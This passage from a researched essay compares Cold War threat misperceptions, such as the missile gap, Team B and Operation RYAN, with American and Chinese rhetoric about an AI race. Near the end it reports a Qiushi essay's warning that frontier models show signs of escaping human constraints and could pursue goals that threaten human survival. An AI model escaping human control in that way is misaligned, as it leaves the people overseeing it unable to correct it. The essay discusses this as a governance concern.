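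Even during the missile gap, American intelligence agencies underestimated the weapons that the Soviets aimed at Europe and Asia. In 1960 they expected 250 launchers for medium- and intermediate-range missiles, but by 1964 there were 709. Their analysts paid most attention to weapons that could reach America, and were puzzled that Soviet planners cared so much about nearby enemies.

Wohlstetter also questioned the link between an exaggerated threat and a larger arsenal. McNamara had opposed a large missile defence system, arguing that the Soviets could overwhelm it, so in that case expecting a bigger threat was a reason to build less. An overestimate can lead a government to race, but it can also lead it to give up on a weapon or look for another way to be safe.

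His finding is strong, but it covers only the number of missiles and bombers, which is one measure of nuclear strength. In the 1970s the United States was putting several warheads on each missile. Garthoff calculates that in 1980 it still had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviet Union's 6,000, although the Soviets had more missiles. So the agencies could underestimate the Soviet build-up without the United States falling behind.

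### Team B

Wohlstetter's articles appeared in the summer of 1974, and the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* credits them with fuelling the national debate on nuclear policy. Low forecasts had damaged trust in the intelligence agencies, and a panel of outside advisers to the president asked for a second opinion. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let three groups of outsiders examine the same secret data as the agencies' own analysts. Two groups studied technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the group people usually mean by "Team B".

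Team B's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that its members were chosen because they took a gloomier view of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Team B mainly criticized the agencies' analysts for "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought like American ones. (Bronfenbrenner's mirror image is a different idea.) In its view, the analysts assumed that Soviet officials saw nuclear war as mutual suicide because American officials did. Team B thought that Soviet leaders believed they could fight and win such a war, were seeking superiority, and might become more dangerous from about 1980.

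In two cases, Team B interpreted missing evidence in a way that made the Soviet Union look more dangerous. The Soviets had spent heavily on finding submarines by methods other than sound, but nobody had seen them deploy a working system, and the agencies doubted that they would succeed within ten years. Team B called the absence of a system "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. The lack of sightings should, if anything, have made this seem less likely. Team B had some grounds for caution, because American experts did not fully understand the technology, and it asked for a neutral review of the evidence. But it treated missing evidence in the opposite way when it considered Soviet spending. It found no evidence that Soviet leaders were ready to cut military spending to raise living standards, and took this as a sign that they were not.

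The team similarly thought that Soviet leaders were cautious mainly because the balance of power was against them, and that they would take more risks if that changed. This is close to the bad-faith model that Holsti found in Dulles, in which a rival's good behaviour is taken only as a sign that it is waiting.

Many of Team B's claims about weapons were specific enough to check later.

| What Team B claimed or feared | What happened |
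|---|---|
| Perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984 | 235 |
| A mobile system to shoot down missiles | The Soviets did not deploy one |
| An upgrade of SS-20 missiles to intercontinental range | The Soviets did not upgrade any |
| Military spending that the civilian economy would not restrain | Leaders had just cut the rate of spending, and did not raise it for nine years |

Garthoff concludes that nearly all of Team B's criticisms of the agencies were wrong. He had worked on the agencies' estimates, so he is not a neutral judge, but the weapons figures support his conclusion about the weapons. Ten years after Team B warned that the Soviets might challenge the West directly, Mikhail Gorbachev was proposing deep disarmament.

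Pipes never accepted this verdict. In *Team B*, Pipes (1986) argued that American scientists had persuaded themselves that nuclear weapons were good only for deterrence, while Soviet military journals had openly discussed how to win a nuclear war. The introduction to the National Institute for Public Policy's *Intelligence Report of Team B* (2025) still credits the exercise with exposing mirror-imaging and other bad habits at the CIA. The criticism of mirror-imaging is fair, and mirror-imaging also explains the tanker forecasts and the low missile forecasts of the 1960s. But analysts can recognize that a rival thinks differently and still be wrong about what it thinks. Military officers in most countries write about winning wars, and such writing does not show that political leaders were willing to start one.

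The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) supported the idea of outside review and found that the two technical groups had been useful. But the committee thought the choice of members for the group on Soviet objectives had determined that group's conclusion in advance. It also criticized the agencies for sending fairly junior analysts to debate prominent outsiders. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart went further and called the exercise cover for a political effort to make the estimates bleaker.

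Team B had little direct effect on later estimates, according to Garthoff, but its conclusions quickly leaked to the press. These conclusions supported the idea that the United States faced a "window of vulnerability", a period when a Soviet first strike could destroy its land-based missiles. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that even if the Soviets could have attempted such a strike, they probably could not have gained anything from it politically, because the outcome was too uncertain and the remaining American forces were too powerful. Pipes later served on President Reagan's National Security Council staff in 1981 and 1982.

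### Operation RYAN and Able Archer

Soviet intelligence made similar errors. Garthoff notes that the surviving evidence, though incomplete, suggests that Soviet intelligence considerably exaggerated Western aggressiveness, and that its estimates always assumed that the West would start any war. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, told its officers that the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack and ordered them to work with Soviet military intelligence to look for signs of it. The operation became known as RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

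Much of what the West knows about RYAN comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for British intelligence. Moscow asked its officers to report things like lights on late in government offices and unusual blood drives. According to Gordievsky, many officers abroad did not believe an attack was coming but sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, and Moscow took the reports as confirmation.

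One of Jervis's safeguards against misperception was to decide in advance what evidence to look for. RYAN, the Soviet program to detect preparations for a nuclear attack, shows that this is not enough. Its officers watched for lit windows in government offices, but people also work late there in peacetime, so a lit window is weak evidence of war. RYAN also gave officers no reason to report signs that an attack was *not* coming.

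Relations were very bad in 1983. In March Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and announced a programme to build defences against missiles. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. NATO was about to deploy new missiles in Europe that could reach Soviet territory within minutes. In early November it held an exercise called Able Archer, in which headquarters staff practised procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in Eastern Europe went on higher alert, and the KGB warned its officers abroad about a supposed alert at American bases. NATO had no intention of attacking, and the exercise ended as planned.

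Historians disagree about how frightened Moscow was. In 1984 American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war, and that much of the alarm was propaganda. In 1990 the president's intelligence advisory board, which had once asked for Team B, reviewed the evidence and judged this conclusion overconfident. It thought the Soviet fear might have been real and the situation very dangerous. The historian Simon Miles, working from Eastern bloc archives, argued in 2020 that there had been no panic, because Soviet commanders knew that Able Archer was an exercise and RYAN was still far from a working warning system.

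Sceptics who doubt that Soviet leaders expected an attack during NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983 seem to have the better case, because a real expectation of attack should have produced more preparations than the few alerts historians have found. But important Soviet records remain closed, and the wider Soviet fear of an American first strike is better documented than any panic over the exercise. Reagan took that fear seriously. He wrote in his diary that month that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them nobody in Washington intended one, and in January 1984 he gave a more conciliatory speech.

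### What corrected the mistakes

Governments were much better at correcting mistakes about weapons than mistakes about intentions. For years, the Air Force and the other services argued over the same test data without persuading each other, until the satellite photographs gave them new evidence. In the Team B exercise, both sides worked from the same data and had no comparable new evidence, and the Senate committee found little give and take between them on Soviet objectives. Garthoff thinks intelligence still cannot fully settle what Soviet leaders wanted, though he has seen no evidence that they ever expected to win a nuclear war.

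In 1962 all the American agencies agreed that the Soviets probably would not put long-range missiles in Cuba. Their guess about Soviet intentions was reasonable but wrong. U-2 photographs revealed the missiles before the Soviets had finished installing them.

A government can count a rival's current weapons accurately from photographs and still misjudge how many it will build later. The Pentagon made this kind of error in the 1960s, after satellites had made the count of existing Soviet weapons reliable. To predict what the Soviets would do next, analysts still had to guess at their intentions.

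### How far does the comparison with AI go?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear weapons to learn how to govern AI. Critics of the comparison point out that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies develop much of it, and that it changes quickly. Hatz replies that such differences can help explain why something that worked for nuclear weapons would fail for AI.

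Satellites ended the belief in a missile gap because analysts could use them to count missiles on their launchers. Satellites can also photograph a large data centre, but a photograph does not show whether the computers inside are training a powerful new model or answering customers' questions. By counting data centres and chips, analysts can at best estimate what a rival *could* build. American missile estimates had the same weakness. Until January 1960, the Pentagon gave Congress figures for what the Soviets could theoretically produce, and critics compared them with what the United States actually planned to produce.

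AI advances also give less warning than missile construction did. Soviet crews usually took about a year and a half to finish an ICBM launcher, and American analysts could watch them do it. An AI laboratory can improve a model by changing its training methods, without any visible construction. If analysts took four years to correct an estimate of a rival's AI, as they did with the missile gap, the corrected estimate would already be out of date.

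AI progress also has no agreed unit to count. The former American diplomat Max Scott points out in *Beyond the Space Race* that this progress is continuous, with no clear finish line, and that experts do not agree on what AGI is. In 1961, a photograph could disprove the claim that the Soviets had 200 ICBMs. The claim that China is "ahead in AI" or "close to AGI" is much harder to disprove, so it could last longer if it were false.

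Private companies know more about their own models than any government does. Like the Air Force of the 1950s, they have expertise that officials need and may benefit from an alarming estimate. The Arms Control Association notes that governments often ask firms to assess foreign weapons that the same firms could win contracts to counter.

AI analysts have one advantage over the American analysts of 1960, who had no Soviet missile to take apart. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek publish some of their models, and anyone can download and test them. A company may keep its best model to itself, so these tests show only the minimum a rival can do. The rival's supply of chips gives a very rough idea of the maximum. Between these limits, analysts have to rely on their judgment of what the rival wants, and this is where an enemy image, or an overly friendly one, can do the most harm.

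## How do American officials and AI companies describe Chinese AI?

American alarm about Chinese AI took shape in 2017, when China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes one American reaction, a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* by the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS. The article placed the United States "at the precipice of another defining moment in history" and rated the new contest at least as consequential as the space race. That year, according to *The New Yorker*, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars so that OpenAI could keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

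Since then, speakers in the American discussion have often expressed fear of China while asking for money, which makes it hard to judge what they believe.

### What officials have said since 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was a bipartisan group of fifteen technologists, executives, academics and security professionals. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which introduced the commission's 2021 report, they argued that the United States "must win the AI competition" and that China was "an AI peer in many areas". They also called it a competition of values, because the Chinese government uses AI for surveillance and repression at home and, increasingly, abroad.

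The commission's detailed advice was milder. NSCAI's *A Strategy for Competition and Cooperation* described Chinese businesses, investors and academics as "integral to global AI development". Their work worried the commissioners only because China had "a single-party authoritarian regime that threatens American interests". The commissioners warned that cutting ties abruptly could do Americans considerable harm, and they recommended a regular high-level dialogue with China to cooperate on problems such as climate change and to raise complaints about particular uses of technology.

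After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, senior Biden officials became more worried about AGI. Transformer reports that the strong form of the race narrative became popular in Washington, along with the belief that AGI was imminent.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) adopted the strong form's advice. All twelve commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which put the "Manhattan Project-like" AGI programme first among its 32 recommendations. They also asked Congress to direct the defence secretary to give AI projects a "DX" rating, the Pentagon's highest claim on scarce supplies. The recommendation doesn't mention China. The report's introduction is almost entirely about China, mostly Taiwan, the Philippines, trade subsidies, and Chinese support for Russia, but it mentions AI only once, in a list of industries that Beijing wants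 to dominate. The call for an AGI race therefore gets its urgency from a general picture of Chinese hostility, and the introduction offers no evidence of a Chinese AGI programme.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. It barely discusses China's aims. The National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish think tank, complained that the plan mentions China twice and lacks "geopolitical perspective". Phenomenal World (2025) describes a shift in priorities behind the plan, from withholding key technology to exporting an American "stack" of chips, data storage and models around the world. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", which makes the race a contest for market share.

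Congress and its advisers used harsher language in the second half of 2026. An August study by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) argued that China was treating data as a strategic national asset, which could give it an advantage in AI. American companies had nearly exhausted the open internet, while China was collecting factory and business data that web crawlers cannot reach. Guancha's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026), a hostile Chinese retelling of a Reuters story, quotes the commission's vice chair, Mike Kuiken, who mainly advised Congress to write a national data strategy too. Kuiken had just led the commission's first visit to China in seven years and complained that the hosts declined many of the delegation's meeting requests. The analyst Denis Simon explained that Beijing regards the commission as a participant in policy, not a neutral fact-finder, so letting Chinese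 executives talk frankly to it carries risk for little gain. As a result, the commission learns less about China from Chinese people and has to rely more on what it already thinks.

On 20 November 2026 two House committees published a joint investigation of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. "The United States has seen this movie before," their chairmen wrote in the foreword, comparing the models to cheap network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. One of the findings listed by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) is that releasing such models is "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". The House Select Committee on China gave its press release a blunter title, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

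### What companies have said

Christopher Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent the White House the company's proposals for the Action Plan in March 2025. OpenAI (2025) contrasted "democratic AI" with "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (CCP stands for Chinese Communist Party). It listed four Chinese advantages. OpenAI said that China, as an authoritarian state, could marshal resources quickly, and that it could push its AI on countries that needed infrastructure money. China could also benefit from the AI rules that American states were passing and from copyright law, which might limit what American companies could train on. OpenAI asked for federal relief from the state laws and for protection of training on copyrighted work. If Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies lost "fair use", the company argued, "the race for AI is effectively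 over". Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document and found China in every policy proposal. Three months later, in *Ideas to Power Democratic AI* (2025), a paper addressed to Europe, OpenAI warned of China's "autocratic version of AI".

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants tighter limits on chip exports and has warned that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it builds powerful AI first. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy", in which a group of allied countries would develop AI quickly and restrict rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a coalition with superior AI-equipped armed forces. The strategy assumes that the rival government is hostile but might accept a bargain. In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese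 company DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that he did not see its researchers as adversaries, but that the government they answer to was dangerous.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicts that the Chinese Communist Party will recognise the importance of AGI, and argues that "the free world's very survival is at stake". The essay calls for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and electrical power. Aschenbrenner then started a fund, now worth over $1.5 billion, that invests in energy, chips and data centres.

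Companies that sell to the armed forces describe the AI race in terms of war. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement reading "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War". Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, which supplies AI to militaries, has described the choice as "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI".

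Meta has mostly used China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would make Americans "fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier, he had been courting the Chinese government. In 2025 the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran advertisements about the AI race. Google's submission for the Action Plan was less dramatic, describing a "global AI competition" in which "policy decisions will determine the outcome" (quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*).

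The chip maker Nvidia uses the same vocabulary as Anthropic but reaches the opposite conclusion. It called export controls "misguided" and argued that America "wins" by "sharing our technologies with the world". Nvidia sees China as a customer that might learn to make its own chips if it cannot buy American ones.

### Four passages against the parts of an enemy image

A text presents a full enemy image if it describes the rival as having hostile goals and comparable power, as likely to act in bad faith, and as a single actor whose party, companies and scientists follow one plan. The table applies this test to the texts that describe China at some length. It covers only the texts themselves, and their writers may privately believe more or less than they wrote.

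| Text | Hostile goals | Comparable power | Bad faith | Single actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSCAI, 2021 | Yes: the regime "threatens American interests" | Yes: the gap "is closing quickly" | No: a regular dialogue would be worthwhile | Partly: companies and academics have their own roles |
| USCC, 2024 | Yes: China wants to displace the United States | Yes, despite a faltering economy | Yes: "blatant disregard" for international agreements | Yes: Xi decides, and nobody can dissuade him |
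| OpenAI, 2025 | Yes: coercion abroad, possible sabotage through AI models | Yes: the American lead "is not wide" | Yes: the free models carry a hidden cost | Yes: DeepSeek is "state-controlled" |
| House Homeland Security Committee, 2026 | Yes: a strategy to create dependence | Partly: near the frontier, but through American work | Yes: cheap models are a trap | Mostly: the Party stands behind the companies |

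The USCC and OpenAI texts contain full enemy images. The NSCAI text expresses just as much worry about Chinese power and is more specific about repression, but it lacks the expectation of bad faith. Because the commissioners thought talking to Beijing could achieve something, they could recommend both competition and dialogue.

The Action Plan and Nvidia's statements describe only competition. The phrase "global dominance" describes what the United States wants from the race, though it sounds aggressive, and it could equally apply to a contest with Germany or South Korea.

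The House text is harder to classify. It calls Chinese models nearly as good as the best, but it also finds that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities taken from American models. A full enemy image includes a rival of comparable power, and a rival that mainly copies falls short of that. The text also gives ordinary commercial reasons for the models' success, such as low cost and the lack of a comparable American alternative, and its first group of recommendations is to build one.

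OpenAI's comments on DeepSeek show how an enemy image can fill gaps in the evidence. The company observed that DeepSeek's models were more willing to explain identity fraud and intellectual property theft, and took this to reflect the Party's view of American property rights. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek spent less on safeguards. OpenAI also counted the free release of DeepSeek's models against them, while recommending in the same document that open-source models be "readily available" in friendly countries because this "will strengthen our advantage". Bronfenbrenner's schoolchildren similarly found a sinister purpose in Russian roadside trees and a harmless one in American trees. OpenAI did have a reason to treat the cases differently, since Chinese law can force DeepSeek to hand over user data. But that applies mainly to people who use DeepSeek's own service, because those who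 run a downloaded model on private computers need not send DeepSeek anything.

The strongest assumption of Chinese bad faith comes from a think tank. NIPP (2026) argued in July that China would sign AI regulations knowing that Americans would obey them and that Party members would make sure China did not. It added that China is behind and so gains by slowing everyone else down. On this view, a Chinese offer of limits is evidence of a trick, much as Dulles took Soviet restraint as evidence of weakness. NIPP cites two precedents, German evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet conduct under nuclear arms control, so its prediction does not rest on prejudice alone. Still, its argument leaves China no way to propose an agreement that NIPP would consider sincere.

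### Counting the race language

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made the first systematic counts. For *Mainframes*, they searched more than 4,000 English-language articles, published between 2012 and 2019 by Reuters, Defense One and *Foreign Affairs*, for descriptions of AI as a race between two or more actors. The number of such articles grew, but their share of all AI articles peaked in 2015. Most used the idea of a race to explain the state of the world. Some used it to urge action, and the Americans most often associated with that use came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

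In a larger follow-up, *Contending Frames* (2021), Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 American news sources between 2012 and 2020. They compared the description of AI as a race with three others.

| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 1.3% |
| World Without Work | 688 | 0.5% |
| Economic Gold Rush | 670 | 0.6% |
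| Killer Robots | 480 | 0.2% |

Competition was by far the most common of the four frames, but more than 95% of the 125,567 articles that mentioned AI used none of them. The study raised a concern that general news outlets were converging on the competitive story, but its own figures suggest some caution. The search looked for words such as "battle" or "rivalry" near a mention of AI, so it also caught companies competing with one another, and Google was the organization that came up most often. Three press release services, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, account for 509 of the 1,702 occurrences, or about 30%, so much of what the study measured was business publicity. It shows that competitive language about AI was common before ChatGPT, but very little about how Americans saw China.

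*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) identifies "AI nationalism" as a theme of the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. It defines this as a belief in competition and hostility between countries, which industry witnesses often invoked. One witness, Rijul Gupta of DeepMedia AI, warned senators against adopting the kind of regulations China has. Elsewhere, companies argue that regulation will let China get ahead because it won't carry the same burden. Companies thus cite China as a reason not to regulate both when they describe it as a heavy regulator and when they describe it as a country without rules.

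*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Liu, Snell and Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the race story to pursue export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. Much of the Transformer article, which one of the paper's authors wrote, draws on it. The paper follows arguments and the people who make them over time, which can reveal motives that a word count misses, but the findings depend on which examples the researchers choose. The researchers are critics of the race narrative, and Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". But the article also names Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), among those that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

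### Why they say it

Many of these speakers probably mean it. In 2021 Schmidt, the commission's chair, said that it had found massive Chinese investment in AI and that the United States was ahead "but that they are catching up" (Defense One, 2021). Later evidence could support or undermine those claims. Biden officials seem to have talked the same way on background. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with the president's senior team "came back to China". Officials also use background briefings to influence the press, but if they had privately thought the threat was just a useful story, they would have had little need to keep telling it there. Some of the policy's origins also lie outside business. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the idea of using computing power as a chokepoint to people who worried about AI escaping human control.

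American AI companies' conclusions about competing with China closely match their business interests. Nvidia sells chips and thinks America wins by selling chips. Palantir and Scale AI sell to the Pentagon and pushed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget. OpenAI trains on copyrighted text and thinks copyright could decide the race. If beliefs about China were the only influence, the companies' positions would not match their products this neatly. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms race story a critical asset for American AI companies because it brings them government patronage. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Ó hÉigeartaigh notes that many prominent promoters of the story stand to gain from it directly, through investments and looser rules.

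A belief that serves someone's interests may still be sincere. Aschenbrenner bet on energy and chips after predicting a huge demand for them, as anyone who believed the prediction might. Anthropic supports chip controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors, but someone afraid of an authoritarian superintelligence would also recommend them. The evidence is more useful for explaining why companies ask for particular policies than for judging what their executives fear.

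The USCC's mandate may explain its unanimous vote better than commercial interest does. Congress created the commission to report on the security implications of trade with China, so, like the CIA in Jervis's example, it has an institutional reason to keep finding such implications. The commission sells nothing, and although one of its 2024 members, Jacob Helberg, has advised Palantir's chief executive, one member cannot account for the whole commission's vote.

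A foreign threat is also useful at home. "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done," Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer. In a Brookings discussion, the panellist Edelman said the United States does very well, economically and politically, when it has a competitor, as it did in Soviet times. But Edelman did not think this drove most American policy, and thought people overused the idea of a race because it was simple. People can also use the threat to discredit domestic opponents. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI regulation, the head of the American Edge Project claimed that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign.

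Political usefulness best explains why the language of a race has lasted. The Biden administration used it to justify keeping advanced chips from China, and Trump officials have used it to justify exporting American technology widely. Because the argument has supported both policies, it cannot depend much on any particular belief about what China is doing. Officials in both administrations may have sincere beliefs about China, but their use of the word "race" does not show what those beliefs are.

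### Japan, and the researchers caught in between

Americans have feared an Asian rival in AI before. In 1982 Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers for AI. American experts warned that Japan would take over the computer industry, and the Pentagon's research agency began its own Strategic Computing programme the following year, partly in response. The Japanese project fell well short of its aims. Japan was an ally that hosted American troops, so a successful competitor could cause alarm without being a military enemy. The comparison with China is limited, because China is also a nuclear power that the United States might have to fight over Taiwan.

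The fear of Japan hurt people who had no connection to Japan. In 1982, two white men in Detroit, a city losing car-industry jobs, beat Vincent Chin, a Chinese American, to death. A witness heard one of them blame Chin for the lost jobs.

From 2018 to 2022 the U.S. Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also prosecuted academics over undisclosed links to China. It charged Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 2021 and dropped the case a year later. The department closed the programme after critics complained that it treated people of Chinese descent as suspects. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at a House hearing in June said that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, while others warned against broad anti-China measures.

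Theft does happen, and a government has to investigate it. The danger to researchers comes mostly from the part of the enemy image that treats China as a single actor. To someone who believes every Chinese company and laboratory is an arm of the Party, a scientist with a former classmate in Beijing starts to look like a possible agent. This suspicion can also damage the American effort. Schmidt and Work thought a shortage of skilled people was the biggest obstacle to the government's use of AI and wanted the United States to win the international competition for talent, and China is one of the main sources of that talent.

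## How do Chinese officials and scholars describe American AI?

Chinese officials usually respond to American warnings about Chinese AI by accusing Washington of trying to contain China and keep its own hegemony, and of a "Cold War mentality" that treats every Chinese gain as an American loss. In the same statements, they present China as the defender of rules that all countries write together, preferably at the United Nations.

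*What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (2025), a Global Times column by *People's Daily* senior editor Ding Gang, compared American technology limits with CoCom, the committee through which Western countries kept advanced technology from the communist bloc during the Cold War. Ding thought Washington was frightened of a "stronger, more open and more influential China". Ding called China "clearly a defensive power" and argued that Americans who worry about China fighting wars with AI are revealing what they would do with it themselves. By this reasoning, any American worry is evidence of American aggression.

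Foreign ministry spokespeople make the same charges more briefly. After reports in August 2026 that Washington would tell the members of its AI partnership that they could not also join rival initiatives, the spokesperson Lin Jian urged all parties to drop the "zero-sum mentality", according to Xinhua's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026). In Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026), the spokesperson Mao Ning listed China's contributions, including an annual world AI conference and a proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which has since opened in Shanghai.

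In March 2026 the press reported that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools that would search China's power grids for weaknesses. Someone familiar with the Pentagon's position described this as a response to China and its "lack of guardrails". Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao replied that the United States had "long been the leading source of instability in cyberspace" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

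### What Chinese military writers tell each other

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, examines what Chinese military specialists publish for one another, whereas spokespeople talk largely to foreigners. It covers every article in CNKI, China's largest academic database, with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. These 140 articles date from 1988 to 2022 and are mostly by officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. The study combined a reading of all 140 with software that counted words and listed those next to "USA".

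Ninety of the articles mention the United States, and they name it more often than all other countries combined. Chinese writers published little on the subject before 2015. Interest grew after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy in late 2014, a plan to keep its military lead through new technology, and again after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a top player of the board game Go in 2016. When the White House published two AI reports that year, many Chinese strategists concluded that AI was becoming American national strategy. China published its own national plan in 2017, and some foreign analysts saw considerable similarities between it and the American reports.

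These writers see the United States as a rival, but they also measure China against it and want to copy it. They write mostly about catching up with it and seldom about overtaking it. "Being backward means being under the control of others," wrote Wang Li, who works for a Chinese electronics company. Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese military's National Defence University warned in 2016 that a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up, because a war might not leave it enough time. This warning is close to the strong form of the race narrative. A few writers urged caution. Li Hao and Du Yanbo thought that adopting AI on the basis of vague ideas could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

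A word count shows how much attention the United States gets, but not whether the attention is hostile. Many of the writers sampled also had a reason to stress Chinese weakness, because they worked for institutions that would benefit from more spending on military AI, as the US Air Force benefited from the missile gap. The sample stops in 2022, before DeepSeek and other Chinese companies came close to matching the leading American models.

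### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published an essay on global AI governance, signed Qing Yuan. In a sentence that drew attention abroad, the writer said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", and that it might even threaten human survival.

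jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, collected reactions to the essay. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of progress. The essay may also express only the journal's view, and it contains no call to slow down. The subject was not new to the Party press, since the *People's Daily* had published a conversation about superintelligence with the AI researcher Zeng Yi in January.

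In an essay, Qing Yuan complains that a few developed countries have 87% of large models and 91% of the industry's venture capital, and that developing countries have little say over the rules. The writer also blames "individual countries", without naming the United States, for treating AI too broadly as a security matter, repeatedly imposing export controls, and forming small clubs that bypass the United Nations. According to the essay, this has damaged trust between the great powers and made it hard to cooperate on military AI or joint risk assessment.

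Qing Yuan repeats Xi Jinping's demand, made in a July speech quoted in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, that AI always remain under human control. But Qing Yuan would begin cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, which leaves out escape from human control, the gravest danger the essay describes.

### Belief or messaging to foreigners?

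Comparing what Chinese outlets publish in English with what they publish in Chinese can help distinguish belief from messaging. The English texts mostly criticize the idea of a race. *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026), an opinion piece by Edemilson Paraná in the state magazine Beijing Review, concedes that the rivalry is real but argues that talk of a race can bring one about. If each side assumes that the other will exploit any restraint, both will speed up. American restrictions push China toward self-reliance, and Chinese advances persuade Washington that it needs more restrictions, even if neither side wants this result. Xiao's *Beyond the AI Race*, an English-language paper from Tsinghua University, adds that governments with little trust in each other may mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack.

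Articles in Chinese use race language more freely. In September 2026 Zhou Li described an escalating "model race" in which the major countries compete to seize the commanding heights of future development. Zhou noted that the Chinese model Kimi K3 had come fourth in an independent ranking, ahead of one of Anthropic's models. Di Dongsheng went further in *China's AI Strategy*, writing that China should use "all available tools—state subsidies, financial support, diplomatic pressure" to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI.

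The contrast is not absolute, since Di and Zhou are individual writers, and Zhou also wants fairer global rules. Sometimes the same statement reads differently in Chinese and English. On 11 March 2026 the defence ministry spokesperson Jiang Bin answered a question about reports that the Pentagon had demanded unrestricted military use of American companies' AI (China Daily, 2026). In the Chinese version, Jiang opposes any attempt to use a lead in AI to seek "absolute military hegemony" (绝对军事霸权). TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* has "absolute military dominance" instead. "Hegemony" is the word Beijing usually uses to condemn American power. One word proves little, but this softening is what one would expect if officials wanted to sound reasonable abroad.

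By this comparison, the *Qiushi* warning looks more like sincere belief than messaging. The essay was published in Chinese in a journal for Party members. On 27 November the *Qiushi* website republished the passage on risks, including the threat to human survival, without the complaints about "individual countries". The editors evidently thought the warning worth repeating on its own. But the essay may have been meant partly for foreign governments, which study *Qiushi* closely. It also came out days before Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

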